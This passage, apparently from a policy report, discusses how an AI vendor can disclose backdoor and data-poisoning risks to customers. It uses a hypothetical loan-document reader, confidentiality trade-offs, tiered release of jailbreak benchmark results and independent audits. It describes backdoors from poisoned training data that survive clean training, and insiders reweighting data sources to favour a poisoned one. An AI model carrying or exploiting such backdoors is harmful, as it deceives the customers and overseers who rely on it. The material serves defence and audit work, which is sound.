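The evidence for further clean training is mixed. A researcher quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2025) described "some preliminary evidence" that it weakens whatever earlier training put into the model. But the most successful backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments survived three rounds of clean training. The vendor could describe further clean training as something it has tried, and include the test results, but shouldn't present it as a cure.

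The comparison with a second model adapts the Australian guidance, which suggests training several models on different data and investigating when their outputs differ. The bank could more cheaply run its files through another vendor's product. If it processes 900 files a month and the two products disagree on 3%, an officer has 27 extra files to read. The bank should first ask whether both products are built on the same open-weight model, because they could then share a backdoor and give the same wrong answer.

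### Objections to disclosure on request

A vendor that gives detail only to customers who ask favours those with the staff to ask and the spending power to get a reply. The bank has a security team, but a mortgage broker with four employees may use the same version of LoanReader, with the same backdoor, and never learn that a page log exists.

Published questions narrow this gap a little. The Australian guidance suggests asking vendors, "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" That is a fair opening question, but a vendor can answer it with a paragraph about its commitment to quality. The broker would do better to ask how many planted backdoors the scanner missed, but would need to know that such tests exist.

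When one customer asks a question that isn't specific to its own account, the vendor could also add the answer to the pack for all customers within 30 days. The broker then benefits from the bank's expertise. The vendor's lawyers may make a shared answer vaguer than a private one, so the pack should include dates, version numbers and test results.

Confidentiality creates a second problem. Suppose the scan report shows that the vendor scanned version 2.0 but not 2.1. The bank can protect itself, but its agreement may forbid it from warning the broker or correcting the vendor's public claim. If only a few large customers know enough to complain, the vendor can satisfy each of them privately and leave everyone else uninformed.

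The agreement could let the bank tell regulators, auditors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and anyone whose data is at risk. It could also end the secrecy once the vendor has fixed the problem, or after 90 days if it hasn't. Filter settings would still stay private, because the bank never receives them.

A secret is also more likely to leak as more people learn it. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with five recipients, 39% with 50 and 95% with 300. The 1% is invented, and real recipients differ widely, but the pattern explains why a confidentiality agreement protects a secret much better among five customers than among 300.

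Microsoft's experience shows how hard a leak is to prove. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws so they can protect their customers sooner. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to breach more than 400 government agencies and companies. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that Microsoft dated the first attacks to 7 July.

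The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft mentioned "multiple working theories on the cause" (Claims Journal, 2025). In 2012, Microsoft accused one member of breaking its confidentiality agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaks.

Microsoft responded by sending less detail, and later, to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. China has required this within 48 hours since 2021, and a confidentiality agreement can't easily override such a law. These members no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw, only a general written description when the patch comes out. Chinese members used to hear at least 24 hours before the patch. The change reduces what members can leak, but their customers lose the head start the programme was meant to provide.

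LoanReader's vendor faces a milder version of the same choice. A general description of its filters would probably do little harm if it leaked, but the exact settings could do more harm, and the bank has no use for them.

### Independent assessors

An independent assessor can examine what the vendor won't show its customers and publish a summary for all of them, including the broker. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, argues for combining independent evaluation with tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The UK Code also recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the system.

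Maple and colleagues have put tiered disclosure into practice. They tested eight open-weight models and found that jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

| Information from the benchmark | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and how much jailbreaks weakened it | Public |
| Results for each type of harm and attack, averaged across all the models | Public |
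| Scoring rules and the measured error rate of the automated judge | Public |
| Each model's results for each type of harm or attack | Authorised auditors and researchers |
| Attack prompts, code and the judge's detailed settings | Authorised auditors and researchers |

Uncertainty was another reason, besides danger, for withholding results. The benchmark used only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and its automated judge made more errors than the team's target allowed. Maple and colleagues decided not to publish detailed results for named models until they could give proper margins of error. LoanReader's vendor could apply the same rule to its scanner and report "6 of 50" rather than "12%", so that readers can see how much evidence there is.

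The team also consulted people who would use the results. Child-safety experts said that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so the team expects to publish them in future. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to keep publishing only averages. The two subjects are about equally sensitive, but defenders can do more with detailed results on child sexual exploitation.

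For LoanReader, an assessor could start with the training log. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends a manifest that would make this possible. The manifest lists each data source and version, along with the data's origin, hashes, volume and processing. The paper also recommends that vendors protect their record of how heavily they weighted each source, because an insider could change the weightings to give a poisoned source more influence.

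The assessor might draw 300 pages at random from the stored training text and look for each one in the log. If all 300 are there, the assessor can be 95% confident that the log omits fewer than about 1% of pages. Sampling the log instead would miss the pages the vendor forgot to record. The assessor could then plant 20 new backdoors in copies of the model, without telling the vendor's engineers the triggers, and count how many the scanner finds.

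The published summary might need only two pages. It should name the model version, the dates and the tests, and report failures as well as successes. It should also list anything the assessor asked for and didn't get, and state who paid for the assessment. Without these last two details, a customer can't tell whether the assessment was thorough or the vendor limited what the assessor saw.

A vendor can sometimes let outsiders inspect material without giving them copies. Microsoft used to run "transparency centers" in China where officials could read its source code to look for hidden backdoors. An AI vendor could similarly let an assessor search the page log on the vendor's own computers. But a backdoor learned from poisoned data doesn't appear in source code, so the assessor also needs to run tests on the model.

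Relying on assessors has its own risks. A vendor that chooses and pays its assessor may prefer one who causes little trouble. The reviewers who get access may also not be fully independent. Maple and colleagues reserve their evidence for authorised reviewers, but the only review of the attack code they report so far is by an MLCommons member organisation. An assessor that works for several vendors is also an attractive target for attackers, because one break-in could expose all of those vendors' filters.

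A summary also goes out of date when the vendor releases a new version, and it covers the assessor's questions rather than the bank's. The assessor could confirm in July that the log is complete, but nobody would know to search it for the accounting-template page until the researcher reported that page in September. The bank would then need the vendor to search the log, share the result and explain what to do about the invoices.
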